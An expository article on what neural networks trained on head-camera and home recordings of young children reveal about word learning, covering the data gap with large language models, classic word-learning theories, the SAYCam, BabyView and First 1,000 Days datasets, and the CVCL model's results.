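# What models trained on recordings of young children's experience show about language learning

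## The question and the idea of testing it with trained models

Children show signs of understanding words in infancy, say their first words around their first birthday, and hold conversations within a few years. They do this after hearing far fewer words than are used to train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some researchers now train neural networks on recordings of what individual children saw and heard, often from a camera on the child's head, and test what the networks have learned. They want to answer a question that predates this method, which is what parts of language a learner can pick up from ordinary experience and what parts require something more, such as knowledge present from birth or a conversation partner.

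### The data gap

The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, roughly estimated how many words a child hears. At the high end, the people around a child produce about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five, and at the low end about 100,000 a month, or 6 million by the same age. These figures are extrapolated from samples, but a direct count gave similar numbers. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, recorded 12 to 14 hours a day in family homes over most of a child's first thousand days, and the transcripts for eight infants ran from about 6 to 27 million words each.

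Developers measure a language model's training text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had about 500 billion tokens of training text by Frank's count. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, gives 33 trillion for the larger of its two versions. That is 550,000 times what a five-year-old at the high end of Frank's estimates has heard, and more than five million times what the child at the low end has heard. Frank estimated the gap in 2023 at up to five powers of ten, and it is now closer to six, or nearly seven for the child who hears least. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, states that a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, a person would need close to three million years to hear 33 trillion tokens.

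The raw ratio is not quite a fair comparison. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of 36 trillion tokens, but they cover 119 languages and include trillions that earlier models generated. An even split would still leave about 300 billion tokens per language, or 5,000 times the child's 60 million words. Language models also know a great deal that no five-year-old does. Frank grants that part of the gap may come from testing, since researchers give models hard reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of help. But testing can't explain the whole gap, because a well-read twenty-year-old has met perhaps 400 million words, and adults could pass most of the tests that language models faced at the time.

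Frank suggests that evolution may have given children a head start over the models, either through early knowledge about objects and people or through a brain that acquires such knowledge quickly. Children also see, touch and smell the things people talk about, and much of the speech they hear is in conversations they take part in. These explanations are compatible. Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute puts most weight on the way children learn. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, Rowland describes them as seeking out experience, crawling towards new toys and pointing at whatever interests them.

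One way to investigate is to train models on less text. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes a competition of the same name that limits entrants to 10 million or 100 million words. This brings the quantity close to child-scale data, meaning training data comparable in amount and kind to what a young child sees and hears. The kind of data remains less comparable, because a transcript can include the word "ball" but doesn't show a ball.

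### Which thing does the word name?

Grounding is the connection between a word and the things in the world it refers to. Making that connection is hard for a child who knows no words yet. Infants are in the position of a stranger imagined by the philosopher W. V. Quine. The stranger hears a native speaker say "gavagai" and point at a scene with a rabbit in it. The word might mean the rabbit, its ears, the grass or the beauty of the whole view, and the stranger can't tell which from that one moment.

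Learning a word in everyday life is harder than in Quine's meadow, because often nobody points. Lila Gleitman and John Trueswell, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, illustrate this with a photograph of a boy at home as someone says "shoe". The picture shows shoes, but also many other objects and events. Gleitman and Trueswell (2020) argue in *Easy Words* that a learner who recorded all of them as possible meanings would face what looks like a hopeless task. The child also can't know in advance that "shoe" names an object and that "look" and "nice" don't.

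Linda Smith and Chen Yu of Indiana University proposed that a child can solve the problem over many occasions, by tracking which things tend to be present when people say a word. This is called cross-situational learning. For example, a child who hears "bat" and "ball" while looking at a bat and a ball can't tell which word goes with which object. Later she hears "ball" and "dog" while a ball and a dog are in view. Only the ball was there both times she heard "ball", so she can work out what the word means by keeping count across the two scenes.

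In *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics* (2008), Smith and Yu tested this on 55 infants aged 12 and 14 months. Each of 30 slides showed two coloured shapes while a voice spoke two made-up words, such as "bosa" and "manu". Nothing on any single slide indicated which word went with which shape, but across the slides each of six words always came with its own shape. After less than four minutes of training, the infants heard one word at a time while seeing two shapes, and 46 of the 55 looked longer, on average, at the right one. In each age group, the preference was reliable for four of the six words.

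That is good evidence that babies can combine information across ambiguous moments, but weaker evidence that they learn their first words this way at home, where they see far more than two things at once and the named object may not be among them. Smith and Yu expected everyday scenes to be more ambiguous than those in their experiment, but thought a larger vocabulary might help. In a similar task, adults learned more pairs from a set of 18 words than from a set of 9, because a larger set provides more evidence against accidental pairings. In a later review with Sumarga Suanda, *The unrealized promise of infant statistical word–referent learning*, Smith and Yu still saw gaps between the laboratory results and a full account of how infants begin to learn language.

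Ellen Markman, at Stanford, thought that a learner needs to rule out most meanings before any counting starts. In *The whole-object, taxonomic, and mutual exclusivity assumptions*, Markman (1991) argued that even an intelligent adult could not consider every possible meaning with an open mind and wait for the evidence to eliminate all but one, so children must have biases. An inductive bias is anything built into a learner that makes it prefer some conclusions over others before it sees data. Markman's *Constraints on word meaning in early language acquisition* (1994) lists three. Children assume that a new word names a whole object rather than a part, a colour or a material. They extend the word to other things of the same kind. They also avoid giving one thing two names, so a child who already knows "cup" and hears "whisk" with both in view will tend to assume it means the whisk.

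Other researchers added a preference for shape, where a child extends a new word to things of the same shape even if their other properties differ. Diessel, in the lecture slides *Word learning biases*, credits it to Landau, Smith and Jones in 1988. Markman was describing children from about 18 months, who learn words remarkably well, and acknowledged conflicting evidence on whether children just starting to learn words have the constraints yet. If they don't, the constraints can't explain how children learn their first words, and children might even learn the constraints from those words.

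A third group of researchers, including Dare Baldwin and Michael Tomasello, focused on the speaker. People talk about what they are attending to, so a child who can follow another person's attention has far fewer possible meanings to consider. In a 1991 experiment by Baldwin, which Gleitman and Trueswell summarise, infants of 16 to 19 months who heard a new word while looking at an object connected the two only if the parent was also attending to that object. Tomasello and others also found that parents who name what their child is already looking at have children with larger vocabularies, although this correlation doesn't prove that the naming is the cause. On this account, a learner who only counts how often words and objects occur together ignores the best clue to a word's meaning, which is the speaker's purpose.

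Gleitman and Trueswell agree that children probably learn their first hundred words or so by watching the world, but they doubt that watching helps much without a strict filter. Their main evidence comes from experiments in which adults watch short, muted clips of parents talking to small children and try to guess which word the parent said when a beep sounds. In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, Medina and colleagues sampled clips from everyday activities such as meals and baths. The adults correctly guessed 17% of the nouns and 6% of the verbs. Most viewers guessed the word in only 7% of the clips, and all of those words were nouns.

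A learner who keeps counts might still learn from many weak clues, so Medina and colleagues tested whether people do. They showed viewers five clips for each word and asked them to guess its meaning after each clip. Viewers who had guessed wrong on one clip did no better on the next than people who had seen no earlier clips. A horse appeared in all five clips for the word "horse", but viewers who had settled on another meaning seemed to have kept no useful record of it. Gleitman and Trueswell conclude that learners store a single guess and test it the next time they hear the word, a procedure they call propose-but-verify. Trueswell and colleagues found the same pattern in two- and three-year-olds with a much simpler task. These findings do not clearly overturn the infant result. Smith and Yu themselves said that their data could not distinguish a learner who tests guesses from one who gradually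 strengthens associations. Five clips in one sitting also provide much less experience than two years of family life.

Gleitman and Trueswell hold that observation fails altogether for words such as "think", because nobody watching a person think would guess that thinking is the topic. They propose that learners use grammar for these words. Adults who read a parent's sentence with nonsense in place of the content words, such as "The florp blepped the dax", did much better on verbs than adults who only watched the scene. Gleitman calls learning from sentence structure in this way syntactic bootstrapping. Learners need to know some nouns before they can do it, which is why the easy words matter so much to the theory.

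### The wider dispute

The argument about first words is part of a longer-running one about language as a whole. Nativists hold that children learn so quickly and reliably because they are born with structures that encode key knowledge of language. Usage-based theorists answer that children's surroundings are rich in structure, and that general-purpose learning can extract sounds, words and grammar from them. *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* takes this view and argues that Quine's puzzle is a poor model of childhood word learning, because a child gets many chances to learn each word.

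Someone's view on one of these arguments doesn't determine their view on the other. They can believe in a whole-object bias without believing in inborn grammar, because the bias could come from the way vision works. Vision in turn might depend heavily on evolution or on what infants see in their first months. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, argue that good visual representations are a prerequisite for learning words, but they leave open where those representations come from.

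Experiments with children can't easily settle such questions, because no one can remove a bias from a child or bring up the same child twice on different speech. Researchers can do both with a simulated learner, but in older simulations a person first turned each scene into a tidy list, such as the words "look", "a", "ball" next to the symbols BALL and SHOE. Critics objected that this hid the clutter that makes it hard to work out what a word refers to. Researchers now have egocentric video, filmed from the child's own viewpoint, and learning systems that can take in the images themselves.

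Those systems are neural networks. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values that together determine how it turns an input, such as an image, into an output. Training means showing it many examples and adjusting the values slightly each time so that the output comes closer to a target. In producing an output, the network converts each image or word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training tends to give similar embeddings to things that are useful to treat alike. In self-supervised learning, the target comes from the raw data, with no human labels. For example, the network might predict a hidden part of a picture from the rest, or the next word from the words before it.

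Some theories say that children need a particular bias to learn words. To test such a claim, researchers can build a learner without that bias, train it on what a child saw and heard, and see what it acquires.

If a model without the bias learns the words, a learner of that kind does not need the bias to learn them from that input, though children may still rely on it. In the best-known trial, Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from one child, using networks that *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) describes as "relatively generic". Networks are generic only to a degree, since every design favours some patterns over others. Researchers can also keep the learner fixed and vary its input, which Feng, Tan and Frank call controlled rearing in *Baby Scale* (2026).

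Researchers can also build a preference into a model and test whether it helps. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a model for child-view video with a built-in preference for objects. The model groups regions of the picture into candidate objects over a few moments around each utterance, then matches them to the words. This improved its matching of words to things in the child's own recordings and modestly improved its results on unfamiliar images, but made little difference for categories whose names were missing from its vocabulary.

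## What recordings of children's experience contain

Only a few collections of home recordings are large enough to train a model on. They differ in where the camera was, how many children took part and how much of each day it recorded, and these choices limit what a model can learn from them.

### The main collections

For the Human Speechome Project, researchers at the MIT Media Lab fitted one family's house with cameras and microphones and recorded daily life from a child's birth to age three. Roy's thesis on the project, *The Birth of a Word*, gives a total of more than 200,000 hours of audio and video. Three years contain about 26,000 hours, so that total must add up many devices running at once. The team transcribed more than 8 million words from the period when the child was 9 to 24 months old. That is about half a million words a month, in the middle of Frank's range. The record was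 dense enough for Roy to look for the child's first use of each word. Roy found that the activities around a word, such as mealtimes, helped predict when the child would learn it. The recordings predate most of the software that could have analysed them easily, and outside researchers still can't access them.

SAYCam has far less footage, but most of it is from the child's viewpoint. In *SAYCam*, Sullivan, Mei and colleagues (2021) describe three children who wore a small headband camera for about two hours a week. Sam wore it from 6 to 30 months of age in Adelaide, Australia, and Alice from 8 to 31 months in California and then New York State. Asa, also in New York State, wore it from 7 to 24 months, stopping because of the pandemic and a new sibling. Parents were supposed to record once a week at a fixed time and once at a random time, which guards against filming only lively moments. They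 didn't always follow this schedule, and most of Asa's footage was recorded between 7 and 10 in the morning. When a child refused to wear the camera, the parents put it down nearby, so some of the video isn't from the child's viewpoint. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* reports 221 hours of footage from Sam, 141 from Alice and 137 from Asa.

The homes were unusual in that all three mothers were psychologists and none of the children had a sibling during the recording. Sam, whose footage supplied the 61 hours used to train the best-known model, was diagnosed with autism at age three and needed no special support by age seven. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* cites earlier studies that found little difference in how caregivers talk to autistic and other toddlers. Those studies are more relevant to what Sam heard than to what he turned his head to look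 at.

SAYCam's pictures are also small and often blurred, and the camera's limited vertical view tends to cut off the child's hands. A Stanford team designed BabyView to fix these problems. They attached a GoPro camera to a child-safety helmet and mounted it upright, giving a view of 100 degrees from top to bottom and 75 from side to side. A single picture can then show both a parent's face and the toy in the child's hands. The camera's accelerometer and gyroscope record how the head moves.

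BabyView held 493 hours of recordings from 28 families and a preschool classroom when Long, Sparks and colleagues first described it in *The BabyView dataset* (2024). By July 2025 the home recordings had reached 868 hours from 31 families, with children from 5 months to 3 years old. The project's *Dataset* page lists 1,428 hours for the second public release, and the 2026.1 release that Frank and colleagues used has 2,701 hours from 51 children. Families choose when to record, and the team asks for at least 45 minutes a week and pays by the minute. The amount recorded varies widely. Among the children whose recordings Frank and colleagues trained models on, one contributed 192 hours and another about 12 minutes.

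Parents in both projects also filled in the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory (CDI), a checklist on which they report the words their child understands or says. So researchers can compare what a model learned from a child's footage with what that child knew at the time.

The First 1,000 Days project at Princeton University returned to fixed cameras, in more homes. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from 15 American homes with 17 infants. Cameras and microphones in the main living rooms ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days per home. The recordings total about 1.18 million hours, counting each of the 4 to 14 devices per home separately. In the eight fully processed homes, they cover between 4,769 and 12,307 distinct hours per home. The minutes in which the software detected both speech and the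 infant add up to between 1,460 and 6,169 hours per home. Even 1,460 hours is more than six times what SAYCam has of Sam.

A camera on the wall can show that a child and a cup were both in the kitchen, but often not whether the child could see the cup. Recordings from such cameras are therefore better suited to studying what children hear than how they connect words with what they see.

*ChildLens* (Suffo, Martin and colleagues, 2026) covers an older group, with 109 hours of footage from 62 children aged 3 to 5 in a German city, recorded by a camera built into a vest. Parents worked from a checklist of activities that included reading a book together and drawing, so the footage can show what such activities look like but not how often they happen. The recordings are of little use for studying first words because the children already talk and there are under two hours of footage per child.

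### From video to training pairs

Vong and colleagues' model learns from still images, each paired with the words someone said at about that moment. Converting raw video into these pairs takes several steps, and each step loses or distorts some information.

The speech has to be transcribed, and students had done this by hand for 16.5% of SAYCam, or about 236,000 words, when Sullivan and colleagues published it. Software has since transcribed the rest. WhisperX, which builds on OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, produces the text of each utterance with its start and end times. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* used it on the recordings of all three children and obtained about 266,000 utterances for training, seven times as many as the earlier hand-made transcripts supplied.

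Long and colleagues measured the errors of a similar system by transcribing 2,242 BabyView utterances themselves. They used the word error rate, which divides the number of wrong, missing and added words by the number of words spoken. In recordings of children aged 6 to 18 months, the rate was 26% for adults' speech and 108% for the child's own. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors, and when a baby babbled, the software often wrote down words that nobody had said. For children aged 18 to 30 months, the rate for the child's speech was 56%.

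Microphones across the room make speech harder to transcribe. In the First 1,000 Days recordings, Raviv and colleagues found a word error rate of 51% between the software and a human transcriber, and 49% between two human transcribers. Much of the speech is faint or in the background, and people disagree about what to write down. Nobody knows how much of it the infants could make out. Transcription errors seem tolerable for training word-learning models, at least, since models trained on automatic transcripts of Sam's videos score only a little below one trained on hand-made transcripts.

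Software also labels the speaker of each utterance as the child wearing the camera, another child, a woman or a man. In the check by Long and colleagues, it told children from adults 78% of the time, but for the youngest group it found only 45% of the camera-wearer's utterances. Without good labels, a model may treat a toddler's mistakes as a parent's speech. Both *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* and Frank and colleagues kept every utterance. Frank and colleagues also tried leaving out the speech labelled as the child's, and this hurt their model as much as leaving out the same number of random utterances. That suggests the child's speech does little harm, although the test depends on the same unreliable labels.

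Researchers using fixed cameras also have to find the child in the recordings. Raviv and colleagues first used simple programs to discard minutes without movement or speech. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether a baby was visible in one frame per camera from the middle of each remaining minute. They compared the results with human labels for 100 random minutes per home. The system found 90% of the minutes when the infant was present, and 73% of the minutes it selected contained the infant.

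The last step is to choose which video frames to keep, since many frames in each second are nearly identical. For SAYCam, *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* took up to 16 frames from roughly the four seconds after an utterance began, and picked one at random each time the utterance came up in training. For BabyView, Frank and colleagues kept one frame per second and matched each utterance with the frame closest to its midpoint. They also removed punctuation and words that appeared only a handful of times, which left 15,608 different words.

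Suppose a father asks "Where's your other shoe?" while his daughter turns from the door to the dog. The model gets the words "wheres your other shoe" and one picture, which may show the door, the dog or a blur. Usually the speaker isn't referring to anything in the picture, and the procedure doesn't check for this.

The pair also omits the father's tone of voice, his pointing and everything that happened just before. It makes the task easier in one respect, because the transcript is already divided into words, whereas infants have to find where each word ends and the next begins in a continuous stream of sound. Long and colleagues note that the images are not divided up in a comparable way.

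### How much of a childhood this is

Frank and colleagues assume that a young child is awake for about 4,000 hours a year, or 11 hours a day. Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of recordings from a 19-month period. Sam would have been awake for about 6,300 hours in that time, so the model received about 1% of Sam's waking hours. By the same calculation, the full SAYCam recordings cover slightly higher shares of the children's waking hours.

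| Footage | Age in months | Hours recorded | Waking hours in that period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam, the part used by Vong and colleagues | 6–25 | 61 | 6,300 | 1.0% |
| Sam, all | 6–30 | 221 | 8,000 | 2.8% |
| Alice, all | 8–31 | 141 | 7,700 | 1.8% |
| Asa, all | 7–24 | 137 | 5,700 | 2.4% |

Frank and colleagues measure BabyView in utterances. Their recordings average 697 an hour, which would come to 2.8 million in a year of waking hours, so their 1,686,105 pairs of frames and utterances equal about seven months of one child's exposure. The project aims to reach 4,000 hours of recordings, or one year of waking hours.

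The BabyView pairs come from 48 children, with an average of 51 hours each, so they show dozens of kitchens, each for a short time. A toddler, by contrast, sees the same cup in the same kitchen at hundreds of breakfasts in a year.

Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 697 utterances may also be too high, because parents are likely to record when people are talking. If so, the BabyView pairs represent somewhat more than seven months.

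A small sample captures some parts of a child's experience better than others. Raviv and colleagues drew random sets of days from each home and checked whether each word's frequency in the sample was within a factor of two of its frequency in the home's full record. The share of words that met this standard rose slowly as they added days, because most words in any vocabulary are rare. A few dozen hours may be enough to estimate how often a family says a common word like "ball", but not a rare one like "pomegranate".

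Families also differ in which words they use. Raviv and colleagues compared the eight homes with one another and with CHILDES, a large shared archive of transcribed talk with children. On average, about half the words in one collection occurred at a similar rate in no more than three of the others. Nouns varied more than verbs. The word-learning experiments mostly test nouns, so a model's score may partly reflect which objects one family often talked about.

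### What the recordings leave out

Cameras and microphones record only sight and sound. A child also learns about a cup by holding it, biting it and spilling what's in it, but the recordings leave this out. They also don't capture the child's aims. A toddler who crawls to a ball has chosen what to look at next, and may have prompted the parent to say "ball". The model receives the resulting footage but has no influence on what it shows.

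A head camera shows where the head is pointing, which is only roughly where the eyes are looking. Sullivan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it is a workable substitute for eye tracking. But if a toy, a book and a dog are all in the frame, the video doesn't show which one the child is attending to. This is a serious loss for researchers who think that children learn words by following what a speaker is attending to. Head movements might provide some clues, but the BabyView project has not yet announced when it will release its motion data.

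The recordings also omit parts of the day. SAYCam includes car rides, walks and visits to a parent's workplace, but most of BabyView is recorded indoors for privacy, and its families don't record bathtime. The First 1,000 Days cameras switched off after dinner, although Raviv and colleagues consider what happens between parents and children at night very meaningful. The footage used to train a model may therefore seldom show a towel or a bedtime story when someone mentions one.

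The families are also a narrow group. Of the first 31 in BabyView, 24 had a parent with a graduate degree, and the 27 that reported their income averaged about $232,000 a year. All but two lived in the United States, 22 of them in California. The First 1,000 Days families, mostly from New Jersey, vary more in income and household type. But nearly all the speech in these collections is English, apart from the German in ChildLens. Fourteen of the 31 BabyView children heard more than one language at home. Frank and colleagues excluded videos that were mostly in another language, which reduced their data from 2,701 hours to 2,441. Research of this kind has barely covered the world's roughly 7,000 other languages.

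### Privacy and access

Footage from inside a home can show arguments, illness, undressed children and visitors who never agreed to take part. Sullivan and colleagues left out videos in which someone was identifiable and hadn't consented. BabyView families can withdraw any part of a recording for six months after it is made. Raviv and colleagues waited two weeks before processing recordings and accepted deletion requests after that too. They received 101 requests, at least one from every family, and removed 297 hours of footage.

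Outside researchers can apply for SAYCam and BabyView through Databrary, an archive for videos of child development. They need authorisation through their institution, under an agreement that forbids them to identify the families or share the videos. Suffo and colleagues also restrict access to ChildLens and review each request. As a result, mostly academics affiliated with an institution can check a result against the original footage.

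The restrictions also affect the tools researchers use and share. Frank and colleagues labelled their data with Google's Gemini, through a service that bars Google from training on the data. They have published their code, but access to the vision encoders they trained on BabyView (the parts of a model that turn an image into an embedding) also requires Databrary's authorisation. The First 1,000 Days families further agreed that the researchers will contact the children again when they turn 18, from about 2040, and that each can then have all of their recordings deleted.

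## Learning to match words to objects from one child's video

The best-known attempt to learn words from recordings of a child's experience is CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning), a model that uses only Sam's recordings. Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake of New York University describe it in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). They meant it as a hard test for the simplest theories of word learning. CVCL can only learn what things look like and which words go with them. It has no built-in assumptions about what words can mean, and it can't follow a speaker's gaze or reason about what the speaker intends.

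The transcripts of Sam's 61 hours of video contain 37,500 utterances and about 225,000 words, an average of six per utterance. Vong and colleagues estimate that this is 0.8% to 2.2% of the language he heard from 6 to 25 months of age. They paired the utterances with 600,000 video frames, about 16 for each utterance.

### How the model works

CVCL is a contrastive model, which means it is trained to give matching images and utterances similar embeddings and mismatched ones dissimilar embeddings. One neural network embeds the images and another embeds the utterances. The embeddings all have the same length (512 numbers in the version that *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* describes), so the model can compare an image directly with an utterance. It compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles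 and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Vong and colleagues first trained the vision encoder on Sam's video alone, without any words, using self-supervised learning. The encoder is a convolutional network, a common design that scans an image with small filters. They then froze it, so that its values no longer changed while the model learned words. On the image side, only a final layer, which converts the encoder's output into the space it shares with the words, kept learning. The model could therefore give similar embeddings to pictures that looked alike before it had learned any words.

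The language encoder is simpler. It has one embedding for each word in the vocabulary and represents an utterance as the average of its words' embeddings. This discards word order, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" get the same embedding. It also gives every word equal weight, although "ball" is more informative than "the" about what is in the picture. When Vong and colleagues replaced the averaging with an LSTM, a network that processes the words in order, the model did slightly worse on their main test.

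The two networks learn to work together through the contrastive objective, a formula that measures how badly the model matches frames with utterances. Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs at a time. Let $v_i$ be the embedding of frame $i$ and $u_i$ the embedding of the utterance that goes with it. For each frame, the model assigns a probability to every utterance in the batch, and the true one gets

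$$p_i = \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i \cdot u_j/\tau)}$$

Here $v_i \cdot u_j$ is the similarity between frame $i$ and utterance $j$, and $\tau$ is a number called the temperature. The loss for the frames is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

$$L_{\text{frame}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

A second loss, $L_{\text{utterance}}$, runs the other way. It starts from each utterance and asks how much probability the model gives to its true frame among all the frames in the batch. The full objective is the average of the two:

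$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{frame}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{utterance}}$$

Suppose a frame shows a ball on a rug, and the batch has only three utterances: "get the ball" (the true one), "time for lunch" and "where's your shoe". Their similarities to the frame are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* reports a temperature of 0.07 for its later versions of the model. Dividing the similarities by 0.07 gives 7.14, 4.29 and 1.43, whose exponentials are about 1,265, 73 and 4. The true utterance gets a probability of 1,265 out of 1,342, or 0.94, and the loss for this frame is −log 0.94, or 0.06.

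If "get the ball" had a similarity of 0.1 and "time for lunch" had 0.5, the true utterance would get a probability of 0.003 and the loss would be 5.8. Training would adjust the word embeddings and the final layer of the vision encoder to bring the frame closer to its own utterance and move it away from the others. The low temperature makes small differences in similarity have a large effect on the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the similarities in the first case would give the true utterance a probability of only 0.40.

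### Why this is cross-situational learning

The model can't learn from a single training pair which word goes with which part of the picture. When "get the ball" is paired with the frame of the ball and the rug, the objective pulls all three words towards the whole frame. The next day someone says "throw the ball" in the garden, and the objective pulls those words towards a frame with a ball and some grass. "The" occurs with frames of every kind, so its pulls largely cancel out. The pulls on "ball" are more consistent because the frames paired with it tend to contain a ball.

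The other utterances in the batch supply a kind of negative evidence. The rug is in view during many remarks that aren't about balls, and each time the objective pushes frames of the rug away from the other remarks in the batch, including any that contain "ball". CVCL therefore has to learn what distinguishes the moments with "ball" from the rest, whereas a learner that only counted what was present when it heard "ball" might link the word to the floor, which is nearly always in view.

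Some of this negative evidence is wrong. If two people mention a ball on different days and both pairs are in the same batch, the model treats each frame as a mismatch for the other utterance. The positive evidence is unreliable too, since a parent may mention a ball that is in another room. *Objects Before Words* adds that CVCL uses only one frame for an utterance at a time, and that the named object may fill only a small part of it. The method works only if true matches outweigh such errors over many occasions.

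Smith and Yu tested this idea on infants. Unlike the older simulations, CVCL has no symbols for objects and no list of candidate meanings, and it adjusts all its words together. Vong and colleagues argue that this avoids Quine's puzzle in its usual form, because the learner never has to search through an enormous set of possible meanings. CVCL also differs from Gleitman and Trueswell's propose-but-verify, because every occasion slightly changes the embedding, even when the best guess was wrong. Its success shows what a learner that keeps such traces can get from a child's surroundings, but it can't show that people keep them.

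### Testing the model with four pictures

Vong and colleagues adapted the kind of looking test that Smith and Yu gave infants into one where the model receives a word and picks the matching image out of four. The other three images come from randomly chosen categories. The model chooses the image whose embedding is most similar to the word's, and guessing scores 25%.

The main test used frames from Sam's own videos, which people had labelled with 22 categories such as "ball", "cat", "stairs" and "kitchen", with 100 trials for each category. CVCL chose correctly 61.6% of the time, averaged over three training runs that started from different random values. A model would average this score if it identified the right answer on 49% of trials and guessed at random on the rest.

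A model could get a score like this without learning what words refer to, so Vong and colleagues trained altered versions of CVCL. In one version, they paired each utterance with a frame from some other moment. This model received the same pictures and words but scored 26.7%, close to guessing. CVCL's success therefore depends on utterances being paired with what was in view when they were spoken.

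Another version used a vision encoder whose random weights stayed fixed during training. It scored 38.0%, well below CVCL but still above chance, and it partly learned a few words such as "sand" and "car". A random network still passes on some information about a picture, and colour and texture may be enough to recognise a sandpit.

As an upper-end comparison, the researchers tested CLIP, a contrastive model from OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, more than 10,000 times as many pairs as CVCL had utterances. CLIP scored 66.7%, only about five points more than CVCL, and CVCL came within five points of it on half of the 22 categories. The researchers also fitted a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, to the output of CVCL's vision encoder, using thousands of hand-labelled frames. This classifier scored 81.6%.

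| Model | Frames from Sam's videos, 22 categories | Photographs on a white background, 64 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| CVCL with shuffled pairs | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CVCL with a random vision encoder | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CVCL | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Classifier trained on labelled images | 81.6% | 90.7% |

The near-tie with CLIP is less impressive than it sounds. CLIP was almost perfect on clear photographs, so its modest score on Sam's frames is probably due more to the frames, which are often cluttered or open to several labels, than to CLIP itself. A frame labelled "floor", for example, may also show a room and a toy. To address possible overlap between categories, Vong and colleagues ran a further test on 15 mutually exclusive ones. CVCL also had an advantage because it was trained on video from the same home, with the same furniture and cat.

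*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* explains that the researchers extracted the model's training and test frames separately, but from the same videos. The model may therefore have partly memorised particular scenes. Memorisation can't be the main reason for its success, though, because a later version trained on other videos of Sam did nearly as well.

The linear probe makes it possible to estimate how much the vagueness of everyday speech hinders learning. When Vong and colleagues trained it on only 10% of the labelled frames, it scored 77.2%, and with 1% it scored 65.9%, still slightly ahead of CVCL. By comparing the number of labels with the number of times people had said the corresponding words, they estimated that one directly labelled example is as useful as at least seven examples from natural speech. A parent who points at a cup and says "cup" provides something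 closer to a label than a parent who says "let's get you a drink in your cup" while looking for it. Still, they found that many words needed only between ten and a hundred ordinary pairings.

Three variants of CVCL scored close to its 61.6%, so none of the design choices they changed explains its success by itself. The version with the LSTM scored 58.9%. One that always paired an utterance with the same frame, instead of a random choice from several, scored 59.3%. One that learned its vision from scratch along with the words scored 58.3%.

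### Photographs of unfamiliar objects

Vong and colleagues tested whether CVCL could extend words to new examples of an object, as a child who learns "spoon" at the kitchen table can recognise a different spoon in a picture book. They used photographs of single objects against a white background, much like the pictures in infant experiments. The photographs covered 64 categories, all with names in the model's vocabulary.

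CVCL scored 34.7%. If it guessed at random whenever it could not identify the answer, it identified the answer on only about 13% of trials. Accuracy varied widely between words. CVCL was right more than half the time on 16 of the 64 categories, beat chance by a smaller margin on another 42, and scored at or below chance on the other six. Both weakened versions scored about 25% overall, which is chance, so CVCL's small advantage does come from matching words with what was in view.

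Part of the difficulty is that many of the words were rare. "Ball" occurred 481 times in the training data, but "desk", "pizza" and "kayak" only three times each. Accuracy also depended on the photograph. Vong and colleagues show detailed results for "butterfly", "bucket", "button" and "spoon". For each of these words, CVCL chose the easiest photograph correctly on at least 60% of trials, but for three of the four there was also a photograph that it never chose correctly. It had learned to recognize some buttons, for instance, but not all of them.

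The white backgrounds in this test prevent a model from using an object's surroundings to identify it, as it could in the first test. In Sam's videos, a model could do well on "car" by linking the word with streets, since the three wrong pictures would usually show something indoors. *Objects Before Words* points out that standard vision models can rely too heavily on texture and background, and that the risk is especially high in egocentric video, where the surroundings fill much of the frame. CVCL's above-chance score on objects against white backgrounds means that it had linked at least some words to the objects themselves. It may also have relied on backgrounds in the first test, which would help explain the drop from 61.6%, but rarer words and unfamiliar objects would lower the score as well.

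Vong and colleagues looked at this more directly with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to its match with a word. Although the model was not trained to locate objects, the highlighted area for "ball" and "car" often followed the object around the frame. For "cat" and "paper", it sometimes fell elsewhere. The researchers hand-picked images in which the object was clearly visible, so the examples show that the model can locate some objects, but not how often it does.

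### Which words failed

Rarity alone does not explain which words CVCL failed to learn. Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* reports that the model was very good at "sand" and "car" but no better than random at "hand" and "room", even though hands are among the things a baby sees most.

Vong and colleagues traced the trouble with "hand" to a coincidence in the recordings, where people mostly said "hand" when Sam was playing with sand. The frames paired with the word were full of sand, so the model learned to associate both "hand" and "sand" with it. The contrastive objective pushes apart frames and utterances that don't occur together, but it doesn't stop two words from sharing a meaning if they occur in the same scenes.

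Markman's biases would help a child here. If she already knows "sand" and avoids giving one thing two names, she has a reason to look for another meaning when she hears "hand". Seeing her mother wipe her fingers while saying the word would also give her a reason. CVCL can't use either clue, and only more varied experience, such as talk about hands in the bath, would correct its mistake.

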